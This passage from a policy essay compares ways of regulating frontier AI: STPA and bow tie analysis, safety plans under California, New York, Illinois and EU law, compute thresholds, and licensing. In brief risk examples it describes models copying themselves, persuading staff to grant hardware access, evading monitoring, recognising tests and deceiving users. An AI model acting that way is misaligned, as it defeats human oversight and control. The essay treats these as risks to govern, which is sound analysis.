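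The risks fell into five categories: sub-optimal performance, goal alignment, superintelligence, over-control and enfeeblement. Enfeeblement generally means that people lose skills or authority because they rely on a machine. The researchers thought the armed forces could manage most of the performance risks through their existing processes for designing equipment. Goal alignment and superintelligence were new problems for conventional safety management.

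An earlier, smaller version of the study had a similar result. *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2022) found that the most critical risks arose when the AGI pursued a goal at the expense of the system's other values (for example, an aircraft destroying its target and ignoring the civilians nearby) or became too intelligent for humans to manage, rather than when it performed poorly.

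The 2024 study proposes controls on AGI developers, within the AGI itself and in the wider sociotechnical system. It identifies where to put controls, but the researchers acknowledge that someone still has to design them. Carl's complaint about *Controlling AGI Risk* applies here too. The study does help set priorities, because it separates the risks that an existing institution can probably handle from those that need something new.

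Kroll and colleagues would object to this exercise. They reject discussions of risk from hypothetical future inventions because such discussions draw attention away from how real systems cause harm. They are right that an analysis of an imaginary system cannot be tested against the system itself. But engineers routinely analyse systems before building them, and STPA is most valuable at that stage. A reasonable compromise is to treat the five categories as a list of things to look for and to base legal duties on systems that somebody is building.

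### Limits of both methods

Different analysts can produce different rules from the same facts. Koessler and Schuett note that there is no standard way to use STPA. In the worked example, an analyst could reasonably have decided that the important control action was engineers granting access, not the officer approving it, and the resulting clause would have focused on passwords and permissions. A regulator that uses these methods should therefore publish its control structure, so that companies and critics can challenge it before the rules based on it become law.

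The boundary of the system matters even more. Le Coze, Pettersen and colleagues (2017) observe in *Sociotechnical systems theory and the regulation of safety in high-risk industries* that regulators who adopt sociotechnical ideas still tend to focus on companies and neglect wider changes, such as public pressure for cheaper services. The draft clause has this fault because it treats pressure from a rival as a cause of early approvals but does nothing to reduce that pressure.

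The methods also produce long lists without ranking the items. A control structure with 20 control actions gives an analyst 80 possibilities to consider before looking for any causes. Mylius suggests starting with the worst losses, which helps, but STPA doesn't estimate how likely each failure is or what it would cost to prevent. Koessler and Schuett recommend ranking risks separately, with a matrix that combines likelihood and consequences. For an unprecedented catastrophe, the likelihood estimate would be little better than a guess. Kroll and colleagues add that organisations often multiply the small failure probabilities of individual components and then ignore the tiny result.

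Getting inside information is a bigger practical obstacle for regulators. According to *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), analysts carrying out STPA usually consult a system's designers, managers, policymakers, engineers and operators, who each know different parts of it. The full method is so complex that the project's researchers asked even willing participants only to help map the system, then completed the analysis themselves.

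An AI company has less reason to cooperate if the likely result is a new legal duty. The regulator can demand the information, or it can make the company carry out the analysis and then check the result. The second option is cheaper for the government, but the company may treat the analysis as paperwork. Kroll and colleagues describe organisations that perform risk management as an end in itself, whether or not it reduces risk. Mylius hopes language models can do more of the analysis. This would reduce the burden on human experts, but it would also make it easier for a company to produce an impressive document that nobody has read.

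In 2023, Koessler and Schuett encouraged AGI companies to use STPA but more strongly recommended starting with bow tie analysis, which is simpler. In a bow tie analysis, a company draws an unwanted event in the middle of a page, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. It then adds controls that prevent the event on the left and controls that limit the damage on the right. If the event is a model copying itself, a cause might be that the model persuades an employee to give it access to more hardware, and a preventive control might be to require two people to authorise access. A consequence might be that the off switch fails to stop a copy, so the company would want to detect copies automatically.

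This was sensible advice for companies with no method, because anyone can draw a bow tie diagram in an afternoon. Koessler and Schuett also reported disagreement about whether STPA found more causes than older techniques or merely different ones. The weakness of a bow tie is that it assumes a simple chain of cause and effect. It would probably reveal that tests can underestimate a model, but would be less likely to show that a correct approval had become unsafe because somebody changed the safeguards two months later. The analyses by Mylius, Barrett and Carlucci came two or three years after this advice and make it easier for others to try STPA on frontier AI.

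Both methods assume that somebody can control the system. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether their approach applies to AGI, since there can be no evidence yet. One hopeful comparison is with a chief executive, who can direct thousands of people who collectively know far more than any one person. But Barrett and colleagues accept that AI may differ from people in its speed and in how widely it can deceive. They argue that even if no arrangement of officers, tests and safeguards could contain a particular AGI, drawing the control structure would be worthwhile because it could show the designers that they should not build the system. Under the draft clause, the officer would then have to refuse approval, but the company would already have trained the model.

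## Principles, rules and safety plans written by developers

Under the draft clause on internal use, a developer has three days to send in its records, but the only requirement for its safeguards is that they be able to "contain" the model. A legislature could replace that phrase with a list of tests and pass marks, or cut most of the clause and only require developers to keep their models under control. Nobody yet knows exactly which safeguards work, and the amount of detail in a law largely determines whether the developer, the regulator or the public has to deal with that uncertainty.

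### One aim in four forms

Suppose a government wants to stop AI models from giving serious help to someone making a biological weapon. It could write the duty in any of these ways (the details are invented):

| Form | How the duty might read |
|---|---|
| Principle | A developer must reduce the risk that its model helps anyone make a biological weapon to an acceptable level. |
| Detailed rule | A developer must remove every document on the health ministry's list from its training data and run the ministry's filter on the model's answers. |
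| Performance target | A developer must ensure that government testers get usable answers to no more than one in 1,000 dangerous questions. |
| Management duty | A developer must assess how its model could help, write down the safeguards it will use, follow what it has written and revise it when tests reveal a weakness. |

Under a principle, the developer bears most of the uncertainty. It must guess what a regulator or court will later consider acceptable, and it could guess wrong in good faith. A detailed rule shifts the uncertainty to the public. Once the developer has removed the documents the rule lists and installed the filter it requires, it has complied, even if the model learned the same facts from documents that nobody thought to list.

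A performance target lets the developer decide how to pass a test, but the public depends on the test being a good one. The test might miss, for instance, a patient attacker who splits one dangerous question into twenty harmless ones. The management duty requires the developer to look for the dangers as well as the remedies. The regulator then has to judge the developer's plan while knowing less about the model than the developer does, and the public suffers if the regulator misjudges.

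Requirements range from vague principles to specific rules, and a management duty can fall anywhere in that range. For example, a law might require only "a safety plan", or it might specify every heading the plan must include.

### Principles first, under close supervision

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting mostly with broad principles. Specific rules give developers more certainty and cost less to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better when the regulator isn't sure what behaviour would be safest. The law would therefore first require something like an acceptable level of risk, then become more rule-based as good practice emerged and regulators gained expertise.

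The right amount of detail depends on the duty. Schuett and colleagues reviewed nine safety practices and thought the law could already specify which categories of information developers must report about their models, but that requirements about training data should stay abstract for now. Researchers don't yet understand all the ways a dataset can be dangerous, so a precise rule, like the list of documents in the table, could be ineffective or even harmful.

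Under the proposal, regulators would need powers to investigate developers and correct bad practice, and some might work permanently in developers' offices. Before releasing a model, a developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Independent bodies would test models and check whether developers had followed their own policies. The government would meanwhile urgently hire and train people who could judge all of this.

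Schuett and colleagues base these recommendations on seven assumptions, and accept that a regime with more rules might be better if any of them is wrong. Three of the assumptions are that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, that many safety practices are still new, and that developers are best placed to invent better ones. These three are still broadly true in late 2026, but the case for keeping every requirement abstract is weaker than it was.

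*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, observes that several once-hypothetical risks have now been documented. Models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. Lawmakers therefore know enough about this kind of harm to write some fairly precise rules, for example on which networks a model can reach while a developer tests its hacking skills. They know much less about how to measure a model's overall danger. Bailey (2026) complained in July, in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, that the United States has no reliable way to do this.

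The other four assumptions are that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, that regulators lack expertise and information, that regulators can nonetheless judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules, and that developers are rich enough to cope with unclear law. Few people would dispute that developers are still rich enough. The assumption about judging practices is shakier, because it only helps if somebody has the job of judging them. Bailey's other complaints were that the country has no agreed process for acting on frontier AI risk and no institution built to do so. If a law requires "acceptable" risk and nobody can challenge the developer's view of what is acceptable, the developer decides whether it has complied.

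Schuett and colleagues admit that poor incentives don't settle the choice between principles and rules. A company could interpret a principle to suit itself or obey the letter of a rule while ignoring its purpose. They think rules should come first when adequate safety measures already exist, people outside the companies can improve those measures just as well, and legal certainty is a priority. Nuclear regulators in the United States largely started with concrete rules and later moved towards principles. They had their own experts to write the rules, and such expertise is the main thing AI regulators lack.

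### The theory of management-based regulation

The laws now in force on frontier AI mostly rely on management-based regulation. This requires a firm to analyse its own risks, write a plan and follow it, although some laws do not require the last step. Regulators of food, chemicals and pollution used this method long before, and *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sets out when it should work.

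Coglianese and Lazer divide a firm's activity into planning, acting and output, and a regulator can intervene at any of these stages. It can require the firm to plan, prescribe its equipment or methods, or limit its output, for example by capping how many pounds of a pollutant leave the factory.

The best choice depends mainly on what the government can find out at reasonable cost. If it can measure the output, it should usually set a limit and let firms decide how to meet it. If firms are similar and their technology is stable, it can identify a good method and require everyone to use it. The argument for management-based regulation is strongest when the government can do neither, because that is when firms know the most relative to the government.

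Frontier AI fits this description, even though only a handful of companies build it and their products are similar. Coglianese and Lazer also count a sector as varied if its technology changes over time, and few technologies have changed faster than AI. Nobody can measure the output that matters most, because it is a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Test scores are a poor substitute if the model can recognise that it is being tested.

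The theory also suggests why compulsory planning might change a firm's behavior. Looking for risks costs money, so managers may not look even when they would benefit from what they found. A firm that has to look may discover changes that help both itself and the public. Food companies, for instance, have their own reasons to keep their products safe. Coglianese and Lazer stress that private and public interests overlap only partly, and that regulators may have to make firms carry out the changes the firms identify. This matters a great deal for AGI, because a safeguard that delays a new model by two months while a rival releases one is unlikely to pay for itself, however well the company has planned.

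### How plans work for food and toxic chemicals

American meat inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, a method known as "poke and sniff" that does little to detect microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture issued rules that require meat and poultry plants to write a safety plan. The plant charts each step the food goes through and looks for hazards at each one. It then chooses the points where it can remove or reduce a hazard, such as cooking, and sets a limit for each, such as a minimum temperature. The plant must also specify how often staff will check the limit and what they will do if the food falls outside it.

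A chicken plant doesn't need approval for its safety plan before it starts work, but government inspectors can read the plan and the records, take samples and make their own measurements. The plant breaks the law if its plan fails to meet the government's requirements. It also breaks the law if it ships contaminated food, however good its plan is.

Massachusetts took a gentler approach to toxic chemicals. Firms that use large quantities must analyse where the chemicals go and plan how to use less, and a state-authorised planner must certify the plan. The law doesn't require firms to follow their plans, and the plans are confidential, so neighbours and journalists cannot embarrass a firm for ignoring its plan.

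The evidence on planning laws of this general type is more encouraging. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) studied the laws that 14 US states adopted for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. Bennear followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants over time and compared changes at plants under these laws with changes elsewhere. The study measured the total quantity of toxic chemicals released, efforts to prevent pollution, and whether plants reported fewer chemicals to the federal inventory of toxic releases. Plants under the planning laws cut the total pounds they released by more than other plants did, and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source by producing less of it.

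Comparing changes is better than comparing totals, because some plants are always dirtier than others. But it doesn't completely rule out other explanations, such as states pressuring polluters in other ways when they passed planning laws. A separate study, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, used differences in when states adopted their programmes and what the programmes contained, and also found strong evidence of an effect on pollution. The plants report their own releases, though, and closer monitoring could push the reported figures up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify them, according to a working-paper version of that study.

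These results are good reason to think that compulsory planning can change behaviour even when the law is weak, but they are harder to apply to AGI. A factory that uses less solvent also buys less, so its plan can save it money, and the state can measure the reduction in pounds of solvent. There is no equivalent measure for the risk of an AI catastrophe. Shell's plant at Moerdijk exploded even though the company had a safety management system. Planning laws may well reduce routine pollution on average and still fail to prevent a rare disaster at one plant, and frontier AI law is mostly about rare disasters.

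### Safety plans in California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws requiring large frontier developers to publish a safety plan. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow a year later. The three laws have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement mechanisms, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, so California's can serve as the example.

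SB 53 calls the plan a "frontier AI framework". An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that late amendments gave it this name, simplified what companies had to disclose and limited the duty to large developers. Smaller ones have to publish only a less demanding transparency report. A large developer's plan must describe how it approaches, among other things:

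- deciding whether a model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, including any thresholds it uses
- choosing safeguards, and reviewing whether they are adequate before it releases a model or uses one extensively inside the company
- using outside assessors
- protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- managing risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers
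- making sure, through its internal governance, that staff carry out the plan

The company must publish the plan on its website and review it at least once a year. The company can black out parts to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Large developers must also send the California Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

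The law requires a large developer to follow its own plan and bars it from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it is doing so. California's attorney general can seek fines for either breach. When plans were voluntary, a company that broke its promises risked only bad publicity.

The word "approaches" limits what SB 53 can achieve. A developer must describe how it approaches outside assessment, for instance, but the law sets no minimum amount. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law provides only "disclosure of intentions". A developer must also act on the intentions it discloses, so this is slightly unfair, but the law sets no standard for how good those intentions must be. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have prohibited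 some deployments, made audits mandatory and created a dedicated regulatory board.

If the law makes companies keep their promises but sets no minimum, it also gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises to withdraw any model that evades monitoring in more than 1% of tests, and another promises to "take appropriate action". If both find a rate of 2% and leave their models in use, the first has clearly broken the law, but the second can argue that holding a meeting was appropriate action. Lawyers will probably advise their clients to write like the second developer. A company can also legally weaken its plan after publishing it, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

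Researchers and journalists read the published versions of these documents, but no official has to approve or grade them. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that campaigns for binding federal standards, objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement would depend on media reports, tips from whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI also quoted Newsom's opinion that the bill "does a little, not enough".

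Of the seven elements of a duty, SB 53 specifies who must act, what they must write and what happens if they don't follow it. It is weakest on who checks compliance. Illinois partly fills this gap by requiring independent audits, which California and New York do not. It also gives employees a better route for raising concerns. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an anonymous internal process in which the employee receives monthly updates and the company's officers and directors receive quarterly summaries. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, which is strange in a system that relies so heavily on insiders. It relies on them because an outsider who reads a plan usually cannot tell whether anyone is following it.

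### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union started from principles. Article 55 of its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models, assess and mitigate "systemic risks", report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act does not specify how much mitigation is enough.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of the missing detail. Its safety chapter requires a developer to write a safety plan and to consider four kinds of risk in every case:

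- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. It must then decide whether each model meets them before putting it on the market, and explain the decision in a report to the EU's AI Office.

Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. Signatories can cite the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while non-signatories must persuade the AI Office another way. In effect, the Act contains the principle, the Code contains the management duty, and each company sets most of the numbers.

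The EU's arrangement is closer to what Schuett and colleagues recommended than anything in American law. Companies still write their own plans, but they send them to the specialist AI Office, which can argue that a plan fails to satisfy the Act even if the company has followed the plan perfectly. Californian officials have no comparable standard to appeal to. The EU's arrangement will be better in practice only if the AI Office has enough capable staff and is willing to challenge a large company on these grounds.

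Enforcement has barely begun. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only in August 2026, and models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. In one discouraging early case, OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. The institute thinks legal uncertainty about the scope of the duty may be part of the reason. Broad wording is meant to catch cases the drafters didn't foresee, but it can also let a company decide that a case isn't covered.

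### What the first year shows about compliance

Evidence from the first year of SB 53 is thin, and much of it comes from people who wanted a stronger law. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found in *Toward a Federal Framework* that the state proposals that became law were modest and mirrored what the industry was already doing. Several leading developers had published safety plans before any law required them, so the existence of a plan in 2026 doesn't show that the law caused it. OpenAI has endorsed the states' approach as the basis for a national standard, which might mean that the laws are sensible or that they are easy to comply with.

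The best independent evidence on the quality of the plans is still the gaps that Mylius and Carlucci and colleagues found, such as no systematic search for hazards or no named person who can pause a model. A company can describe its "approach" to every topic on California's list and still leave those gaps.

In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI alleges that all three of the top developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises within the past two years, and that no outside standard prevented it.

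Most of those two years came before SB 53 took effect, so the accusation applies more to voluntary plans than to the law. A company may have a good reason to drop a commitment, such as learning that a test was useless. An outsider would need to compare each old commitment with its replacement, and with what the company then did, to tell whether the change was a sensible revision or a retreat.

California had not settled how detailed a safety plan should be either. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still listed this among the choices facing the state in November 2026, more than ten months after the law took effect. Until officials decide, a company can reasonably say that its vague plan complies.

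### Transparency first, or standards set by government

John Bailey defends the states' approach in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study for the American Enterprise Institute, which generally favours free markets. He calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules, and says it holds developers to their safety commitments. His argument resembles the case for "trust but verify", the approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025) outlined before SB 53 passed. Disclosure gives lawmakers evidence while they decide between acting early, which may entrench bad rules, and waiting, which may leave people exposed.

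On 16 September 2026, a month before Bailey's study appeared, ARI and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the leaders of the US Senate to ask for binding federal standards. They argued that transparency will keep falling short without such standards, and that the government, not AI companies, should set them. They cited that summer's incidents involving groups of AI agents, and complained that the public and lawmakers cannot tell whether companies are following even their own commitments. The signatories also want mandatory independent audits, and want states to remain free to go further than Congress.

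Bailey's point about speed is a strong objection to detailed rules but a weaker one to government standards in general. A standard could set how much risk is acceptable, or what a developer must demonstrate before release, and leave the method to the developer. Standards of that kind go out of date slowly. The coalition has a different problem, which Bailey identified in July. The government has no reliable way to measure the risk and no institution ready to act on it. Officials who cannot yet judge a safety plan will struggle to write the standard it must meet.

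ARI's August 2026 blueprint proposes that the government set binding standards of adequacy for safety plans on a fixed cycle. Developers would still write the plans, but the government would do most of the checking itself. The fixed cycle is a good idea because it forces officials to revisit a standard before it becomes obsolete. It also addresses a weakness in the transparency-first approach, which relies on lawmakers to tighten the rules once they have the evidence but sets no deadline for doing so.

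Both sides would keep safety plans, and both accept that developers have knowledge the government needs. They disagree about who should decide today whether a plan is good enough. The coalition has the better argument here, because a company competing to release the next model shouldn't be the only judge of how much danger the public will accept. That doesn't mean Congress should write detailed rules now. A law could add one sentence to the Californian model, requiring a plan's safeguards to be adequate for the risks, and let a regulator reject plans that fail this test. Precise rules would make sense where practice is already fairly settled, for example on what developers must report.

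California may move in this direction itself. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 Newsom proposed baseline safety standards for developers, mandatory outside oversight and a power to shut systems down. A baseline that only repeats what companies already promise would change the present law little.

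## Which companies and models a rule covers

Newsom's proposed baseline and the draft clause on internal use, which begins "A frontier developer must not", would both have to define "developer", because a company will first want to know whether the law applies to it.

A legal duty usually applies only when the law covers someone and an event triggers the duty, as a red light triggers a driver's duty to stop. For AI, the event is often simple to define, such as the release of a model. Coverage is harder to define because lawmakers want to cover whoever might cause a catastrophe. Nobody can measure that risk directly, so they have to use something measurable that tends to go with it.

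### Computation, revenue, capability or the whole company

Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. More computation has generally produced more capable models, and a company can estimate the total before training starts, so legal duties can apply before the model exists. For these reasons, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using it as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look, but not to decide what safeguards they need.

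Lawmakers use revenue thresholds to spare small companies, and accountants already calculate revenue. But revenue has little to do with danger, since a company could raise $10 billion from investors, sell nothing and still train a dangerous model.

Measured capability is closest to what lawmakers care about. A law could apply once tests show, for example, that a model can break into a well-defended network. But Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in the Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that this would reward companies for not testing their models. Dangerous capabilities may also appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. Both objections are weaker if the law already covers the company for another reason and requires it to run the tests. SB 53 works roughly like this, since a large developer's safety plan must describe any capability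 thresholds it uses.

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer entity-based regulation, in which a rule covers a company as a whole based on criteria such as how much it spends on AI research.

### The lines in five laws

The three state laws combine a threshold for the model with a threshold for the company. So does the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill that would set national rules. The EU uses only a model threshold.

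| Law | Operations used in training | Size of the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | No line |
| SB 53 (California) | More than 10^26 | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| RAISE Act (New York) | More than 10^26 | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | More than 10^26 | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" developers | More than 10^26 | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, both over three years |
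| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developers | More than 10^26 | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, both over three years |

The EU presumes that a model above its line poses systemic risk, but the provider can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also add a model from below the line after considering its abilities, number of users and similar evidence. Under the American laws, a company that has trained a big enough model but is below the company line still has some lighter duties. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the bill's sponsors, the federal tiers are cumulative, so a very large developer must also meet all the requirements for smaller ones.

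The federal revenue threshold is $50 million over three years, or about $17 million a year, so it is even further below the states' $500 million than it first appears. A heavily funded company with one modest product would count as large under the federal bill but not in California. A company with no product would not count as large under either.

The heavier duties apply only to a company that meets every test in its row, so a company can avoid them by falling short on any one. This requirement matters more than the exact figures. A law that applied the duties to any company meeting at least one test would be harder to avoid, but it would also cover some companies that pose little danger, such as a large retailer that spends heavily on AI for its warehouses.

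### A model just below the line

Engineers usually estimate training computation by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, mostly its weights, and tokens are the fragments of text or other data it learns from. The factor is six because each parameter is used in about two operations when the model makes a prediction about a token, and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust the model. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

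A model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations

This is nearly ten times the EU threshold but 4% below the American one. If the company had no larger model, it could stop there and stay outside the state laws.

The model's training would probably continue after the first long run, because developers then train a model further to follow instructions, solve problems and use tools. The federal bill counts this later training towards the total, as California's law does. The model is only 4 × 10^24 operations below the line, and another 1.7 trillion tokens of training would use that up. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported in 2025 that industry observers thought later training took 10 to 20% of a model's total. This model would finish over the line at either share, with about 1.07 × 10^26 operations at 10%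 and 1.2 × 10^26 at 20%.

Suppose the model writes 1.4 trillion tokens of practice problems with solutions, and the company then trains it on them. The training brings the total to about 9.94 × 10^25 operations, still just below the threshold. Writing the material takes about 1.1 × 10^24 more, which would bring the total just above it. The company's legal position would depend on whether writing the material counts as training.

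An explanatory passage in the EU's Act says generating such data counts. The federal bill mentions the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and "other substantial modification", but not data. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask similar questions about a run that crashes and restarts from an earlier point and a model that keeps learning after release. Lawmakers can answer all of these questions, but if each state does so separately, the same model might be covered in Illinois and not in New York.

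### What computation misses

Even an accurate total of the computation used to train a model can be a poor guide to what the model can do. The simplest reason is that training methods improve. If researchers learn to get the same abilities from a third of the computation, a new model trained with 9.6 × 10^25 operations could stay below the threshold while matching an older one that took nearly 2.9 × 10^26.

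Distillation has a similar effect. A company trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the small model picks up some of the stronger one's abilities. The small model's computing total does not include the computation used to train the stronger model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the new model cost more than $5 million. California's definition has no such clause.

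Developers can also use more computation when a model is in use, by letting it work on a question for longer. OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, was an early example. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the much smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, although it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The same model can therefore be more or less dangerous depending on how much computing power its user can afford, and nobody can tell this from the total computation used to train it.

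Teams of agents make it harder to decide which models a rule should cover. A developer can run hundreds of copies of a small model and give each one part of a task. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that such a team is safer than one large model just because its members were cheap to train. The incidents with groups of agents in the summer of 2026 support them at least to the extent of showing that a regulator has to look at more than one model at a time.

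The 10^26 threshold is still useful despite these gaps. Ball and Ramakrishnan expected the most powerful models of the next few years to pass any threshold set in 2025, because companies keep using more computation. They were more worried that ordinary models would pass it too, and that a regulator with few experts would have to read paperwork about products nobody considers dangerous. The company thresholds in the American laws reduce that problem. The EU has no company threshold, and its model threshold is ten times lower, so it depends more on the Commission to keep the number of covered models manageable.

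### The argument for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue mainly that many of the risks don't arise from the properties of any single model. An AI company might fail to protect a secret training method, which a foreign government then steals and uses to build its own models. It might hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent such failures. A duty that applies only to a model's properties would not cover any of these cases.

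Two models can also be more dangerous when a company lets them work together, even if neither is alarming alone. In one of the paper's examples, one model is a very capable agent without secret knowledge of biological weapons, and the other is weaker but has that knowledge.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI companies are more like banks than drug makers, because they constantly change their models and have to keep watching for new attacks on them. American regulators approve drugs one at a time because a drug stays much the same after it leaves the factory. Much of financial regulation applies to the bank itself, because a badly run bank can quickly make a safe product risky.

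Their sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A covered company could report any dangerous abilities it had found, both at regular intervals and before major decisions. This avoids arguments about whether an update is a "new" model. Ball has also drafted a statute whose threshold is an average of 25 million monthly users in the United States. That threshold would work poorly for duties about internal use, because a model that is never released has no outside users.

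People who prefer to regulate models can reply that a dangerous model stays dangerous after it leaves the company that made it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can run it, including people who spend far less than $1 billion. A small company might also train a dangerous model cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread in these ways, and they admit they have no "very good answer" for models behind the frontier. They still think the largest developers would need special attention. That is reasonable, but the gap in their approach is serious if cheaper training is also the main reason for distrusting rules based on computation.

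Supporters of regulating how AI is used argue that developers should be free to experiment, and that the law should step in where AI could hurt someone. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer with the example of Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill on discrimination by AI systems that covered any automated decision with a material effect on access to a job. A firm that advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to write an impact assessment because an algorithm chose who saw the advertisement. This is a good objection to a broad law, but it doesn't apply to a narrow law, such as a ban on letting an AI agent open a dam's gates without human approval. Their better argument is that users usually can't detect that a model learned during training to deceive people, so the duty to detect it has to fall on whoever trained the model.

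The American laws already combine the two approaches. They cover a developer based on the models it trains, then impose duties on the company, including some about its security and management. Ball and Ramakrishnan called this a sensible intermediate step, but they would want to close one gap. A company could spend $10 billion on teams of small models and remain outside the law as long as none of those models passed 10^26 operations in training.

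A company might also try to split itself up so that no part crosses the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts and regulators would recognise this as evasion, as they do in banking and labour law, and the American laws add a company's affiliates to its total. But the U.S. House of Representatives text of the federal bill defines an affiliate as one that has control, or is under control, "through an intermediary". Read literally, that leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. This is probably a drafting error, and California's law avoids it by covering direct and indirect control.

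### Registration and moving the line

A regulator can't enforce a threshold without knowing which companies have crossed it. The EU requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. New York requires large developers to file a registration statement about themselves and their owners with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The Paypers, a trade news site, reported in November 2026 that registration had opened ahead of the law taking effect. The federal bill would require similar statements.

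Registration gives officials a list of companies to contact and makes it harder for a company to say later that it didn't think the law applied. But companies still calculate their own totals. The developer of the model with 9.94 × 10^25 operations would not register if it left out the practice material, and the office might never find out. A remedy that would take little effort is to require companies to report their calculation once they reach half the threshold, without imposing any of the other duties.

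The thresholds will also need to change. The European Commission can change its threshold as technology develops. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary at the Department of Commerce would review the thresholds at least every two years and could "increase" them, but would have no power under the bill to lower them.

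This restriction conflicts with the bill's own instructions. The under secretary must aim to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware. As algorithms become more efficient, a dangerous model takes fewer operations to train, which is a reason to lower the computation line. If training one came to require only 3 × 10^25 operations, the under secretary could report this in a published review but would have to leave the line at 10^26 until Congress acted.

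There is a case for the restriction because it prevents an appointed official from bringing hundreds of new companies under the law without a vote, and start-ups can plan knowing that the threshold won't unexpectedly be lowered to include them. Congress could keep most of that protection by allowing reductions only after public consultation and with a long notice period. The bill already requires both for increases, which can take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule.

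The sponsors have since revised the bill. On 19 November 2026, Targeted News Service carried Trahan's announcement of a section-by-section summary of the updated version, but the full text was still to come. A summary isn't enough to settle this point, because the official's power depends on whether the clause uses the word "increase" or "change".

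## Licences and government review before training or release

Under the American state laws, a company above the thresholds can train, use and sell a model without anyone's permission, but it must publish a safety plan and answer for breaking it. A stricter law would make the company wait for permission. People usually call this licensing, but they use the word for at least four arrangements that would work very differently.

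### What a developer would have to ask for

A government could license AI companies as it licenses banks, require a permit for each large training run, or approve each finished model before release, as it does with medicines. It could also ask to see a model early without having the power to block it. This last arrangement isn't really a licence, although American officials have compared something very like it to drug approval.

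The table gives a plausible version of each. Only the time limits in the last row come from actual American proposals.

| Mechanism | What the developer submits | Who decides, and by what test | Time | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company licence | Evidence about its security, managers, safety staff and finances | A regulator judges whether the company is fit to do this work | Months, with renewal every few years | The company may not train or sell covered models |
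| Training permit | A plan for one run, with its computing, security and tests along the way | A regulator judges whether the company could contain the result | Weeks or months before the run | The run does not start |
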